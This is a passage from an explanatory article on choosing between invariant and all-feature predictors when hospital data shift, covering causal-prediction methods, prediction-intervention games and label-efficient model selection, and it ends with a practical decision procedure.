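| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 | $1/3 + t^2/9$ |

The all-feature predictor is the best choice until $t$ reaches about 1.22, after which the set with the stable symptom is best. The parents-only predictor doesn't beat the all-feature one until $t$ exceeds 2.45.

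Using the output of invariant causal prediction as a predictor can be dangerous, as the first row shows. If two source hospitals differ only in $X_1$, the method correctly identifies $X_1$ as a parent, because all eight accepted sets contain it. But predicting from $X_1$ alone is the worst of the four choices in the table, because $X_2$ shifts in the target. Invariant risk minimisation wouldn't help, because the all-feature predictor is also invariant across those two hospitals.

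Kostin and colleagues' procedure starts with all the accepted sets and uses target labels to narrow them down:

1. Fit a linear predictor to each candidate set on the source data, and include the all-feature predictor.
2. Divide the target labels into two halves, and fit an ordinary regression to the first half.
3. Drop every candidate whose predictions are too far from that regression's. If none remain, use the regression itself.
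4. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into one predictor that performs nearly as well as the best of them.
5. Drop candidates whose predictions are too far from the combined predictor's, then combine the rest again. Repeat until no more drop out.

Step 3 protects against *negative transfer*, which means doing worse with source data than with the hospital's own labels alone. The allowed distance in step 3 is proportional to the number of features divided by $n$, the number of target labels. In step 5, the allowed distance is proportional to the logarithm of the number of remaining candidates, divided by $n$.

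If source data are plentiful and the best candidate is close to the best possible linear predictor, the procedure matches that candidate's risk as long as every other candidate's risk is higher by at least about

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{n}.$$

The required gap grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 8 candidates to 512 only triples it. The actual difference between predictors matters more. In the skin-cancer example, the all-feature predictor and the best invariant one differ by 0.83 at $t = 3$ but only 0.083 at $t = 1.5$. Telling them apart therefore takes about ten times as many labels at the smaller shift, though a wrong choice there also does only a tenth as much harm.

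Kostin and colleagues prove that a better algorithm couldn't avoid this limit. With two candidates and unlimited source data, if $n$ is below some constant divided by $\Delta$, every method has cases where, with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero, its risk exceeds that of the best possible linear predictor by at least $\Delta/8$. This applies even to methods that combine the candidates instead of choosing one. It is still unknown whether longer lists of candidates require the extra logarithm.

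The theorem also requires a minimum number of target labels, slightly more than proportional to the number of features. It doesn't give usable constants, so a hospital can't use it to calculate a sample size. In simulations of the skin-cancer example, with as few as four labels, the procedure followed the all-feature predictor at small shifts and the best invariant one at large shifts. At medium shifts, its risk with four labels rose above that of the best invariant predictor, especially when the list of candidates was long. Using eight labels reduced the problem.

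Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on real data. The first experiment used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with an adjustable lamp and sensors. They took three settings as sources and a new intervention as the target, and compared their procedure with invariant causal prediction, anchor regression and simpler methods. The second experiment used the activity of ten genes in human cells, with one gene as the label. No set of genes passed the invariance test, probably because of hidden common causes, so they treated all 512 subsets of the other nine genes as candidates.

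The paper reports that its experiments support the theory, but it gives the results only as curves of target error against the number of labels. The gene experiment is in any case weak evidence that causal knowledge helps, because it uses a list of every subset of features. Such a list contains no causal information, so any gain comes from the source data and the target labels.

### When people react to the predictor

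There is a strong argument for invariant sets when the predictor itself causes the shift. Suppose an insurer sets car premiums using the number of safety features and the colour of the car. Drivers can lower their premiums by adding safety features, which also prevents accidents, or by choosing another colour, which doesn't. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, call this a *prediction-intervention game*, in which a leader publishes a predictor and a follower then changes the mechanisms of certain features to suit its own aims. The follower can't change the label's mechanism.

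Their main candidate is the *stable blanket*, the most predictive invariant set from the earlier rule for known causal graphs, minus any features that add no information. For the lung disease, if staff can change only who gets the portable scanner, the stable blanket is smoking and the blood test. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for any intervention, a predictor based on the stable blanket has a risk no higher than that of any predictor, such as the parents-only one, that avoids the manipulable effects and everything downstream of them.

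That result compares predictors under the same intervention, but a follower may respond differently to each predictor. The stable blanket still does at least as well as the parents if the follower wants to maximize the leader's risk, or if it wants a high or low prediction and weighs that against a penalty that doesn't depend on the predictor. The parents can do better if the follower has other aims.

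Beating the all-feature predictor requires stronger conditions. The stable blanket has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors if two conditions both hold: the follower can turn every manipulable effect of the label into pure noise, and no other effect of the label is downstream of a manipulable one. Kühne and colleagues also prove a version in which the follower can make the manipulable effects and everything downstream of them useless without changing the distribution of the stable blanket.

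Their counterexample shows why the condition about downstream effects matters. Suppose half of the patients are sick, and staff can assign the portable scanner in any way they like. Scans from the fixed machine are always right, but scans from the portable one are wrong 10% of the time. The scan is an effect of both the disease and the choice of machine, so the stable blanket is empty. Its predictor gives every patient a 50% chance of disease, for an average squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses the scan and the type of machine has an error of at most 0.09, however staff assign the machines. Because the machine has only a limited effect on the scan, discarding the scan increases the error more than any change in how staff assign the machines could.

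Kühne and colleagues also ran the game on a light tunnel. The leader predicted a yes-or-no label derived from one light sensor, while the follower tried to lower the average prediction by changing another sensor's readings. The follower strongly influenced only the all-feature predictor, which also had the highest error when large changes were possible.

In the published graph for the device, the stable blanket contained only the lamp's colour settings. Independence tests contradicted that graph, possibly because background light affected several sensors. A method that searched three training environments for invariant and predictive sets of features also selected the readings at a third sensor. Its predictor matched the lowest error once the follower could choose among at least a tenth of the 49 environments. So even for a laboratory device, relying on the published graph would have discarded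 useful features.

### Choosing without target labels

An analyst with no target labels might estimate each predictor's risk on the target and choose the predictor with the lowest. Under covariate shift, this means weighting the source validation examples by how common they are in the target relative to the source, a method that Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller described in 2007 as importance-weighted cross-validation. It is hard to decide which features the weights should depend on.

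The next table shows the error rates of two predictors under two scanner policies in the lung-disease example, with 60% smokers at the second hospital. One predictor uses smoking and the blood test, and the other also uses the scanner.

| Policy at second hospital | Predictor | True error | Estimate with weights from its own features | Estimate with weights from all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
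| Portable scanner for everyone | Smoking, blood test | 9.2% | 9.2% | 18.6% |
| | All three | 11.4% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Portable scanner for nobody | Smoking, blood test | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.8% |
| | All three | 14.0% | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Importance weights computed from all features lead to the wrong choice of predictor both times. They assume covariate shift for the full set of features, and if that were true, a well-fitted all-feature predictor would be the best possible. Nastl and Hardt suggest a related reason why all-feature predictors do so well. If groups differ only in how common each kind of example is, a classifier that is optimal for one group is optimal for all. Importance weighting can't detect that a feature's mechanism has changed, although it can correct for a badly fitted model.

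Weights from each predictor's own features do better under the first policy and fail under the second. The estimate for the invariant predictor is right each time, but the other estimate can be too high or too low. For a predictor that reports the source hospital's disease rates, average confidence equals one minus this estimated error, so it would be wrong in the same way.

Agreement between candidates is even less reliable, because predictors that share features make the same mistakes. When everyone has a portable scan, the all-feature predictor and the one that uses the blood test and scanner give identical answers. Each agrees with the smoking-and-blood-test predictor on 94.6% of patients. The three-classifier formula would therefore estimate an error rate of zero for the identical pair and 5.4% for the third predictor. The true rates are 11.4% for the pair and 9.2% for the third, so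 relying on the formula would mean choosing a less accurate predictor. Adding more candidates that use the same blood test would only enlarge the majority.

With data from several source hospitals, the analyst can compare the candidates by leave-one-environment-out validation. Ploddi and colleagues describe a study by Reps that held out each of five healthcare databases in turn and combined the models from the other four. Combining the models improved the ranking of patients in a new database, but the predicted probabilities were still poorly calibrated. The analyst can also consider performance at the worst hospital, not just the average, or prefer models that pass tests of conditional independence. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that choosing by such tests worked better than choosing by validation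 accuracy. Its own method had the best accuracy in the worst group but was only competitive on average. None of these checks can detect a mechanism that changes for the first time at the new hospital.

The hospital can still use unlabelled patients to bound how much the choice matters. The error rates of two predictors can't differ by more than the share of patients on whom they disagree. When everyone has a portable scan, the two predictors in the table disagree only on non-smokers with a positive blood test, who make up 5.4% of patients. If a 5.4-point difference in error rate wouldn't matter to the hospital, it can use either predictor.

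If the difference matters, the patients to diagnose are those on whom the two predictors disagree. Because the label is yes or no, exactly one predictor is correct for each of these patients. Here the smaller predictor is correct for 70% of them, so if 15 were chosen at random and diagnosed, it would be correct more often than the other predictor about 95% of the time. Finding 15 such patients in a random sample of everyone would take about 280 diagnoses.

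### An order for the decision

1. List the mechanisms that may differ at the new hospital. If the disease itself may arise differently there, stop and collect diagnoses for a random sample of patients, because even the causal parents may no longer predict it in the same way.
2. Fit an all-feature predictor and one that uses the largest feature set the graph or the invariance tests support. Add a parents-only predictor if there are doubts about the effects in that set. Tune them all equally.
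3. Compare them at each source hospital in turn, leaving that hospital out of the training data. Make the all-feature predictor the default if it does better and nobody expects a larger shift at the new hospital. Make the invariant predictor the default if people can manipulate the other features, or if the hospital knows that the mechanism of an important one has changed a lot.
4. Run the candidates on unlabelled patients from the new hospital. If they disagree too rarely to matter, keep the default and go to step 6.
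5. Otherwise, stop and diagnose a random sample of the patients on whom they disagree, then choose the predictor that is right more often. If the results are too close to call, keep the default. For a long list of linear predictors, use Kostin and colleagues' procedure on a random sample of all patients instead.
6. Diagnose a fresh random sample of all patients and calculate an upper limit on the chosen predictor's error rate, using prediction-powered estimates if diagnoses are scarce. If the limit is higher than the hospital can accept, collect more diagnoses or reject the predictor.
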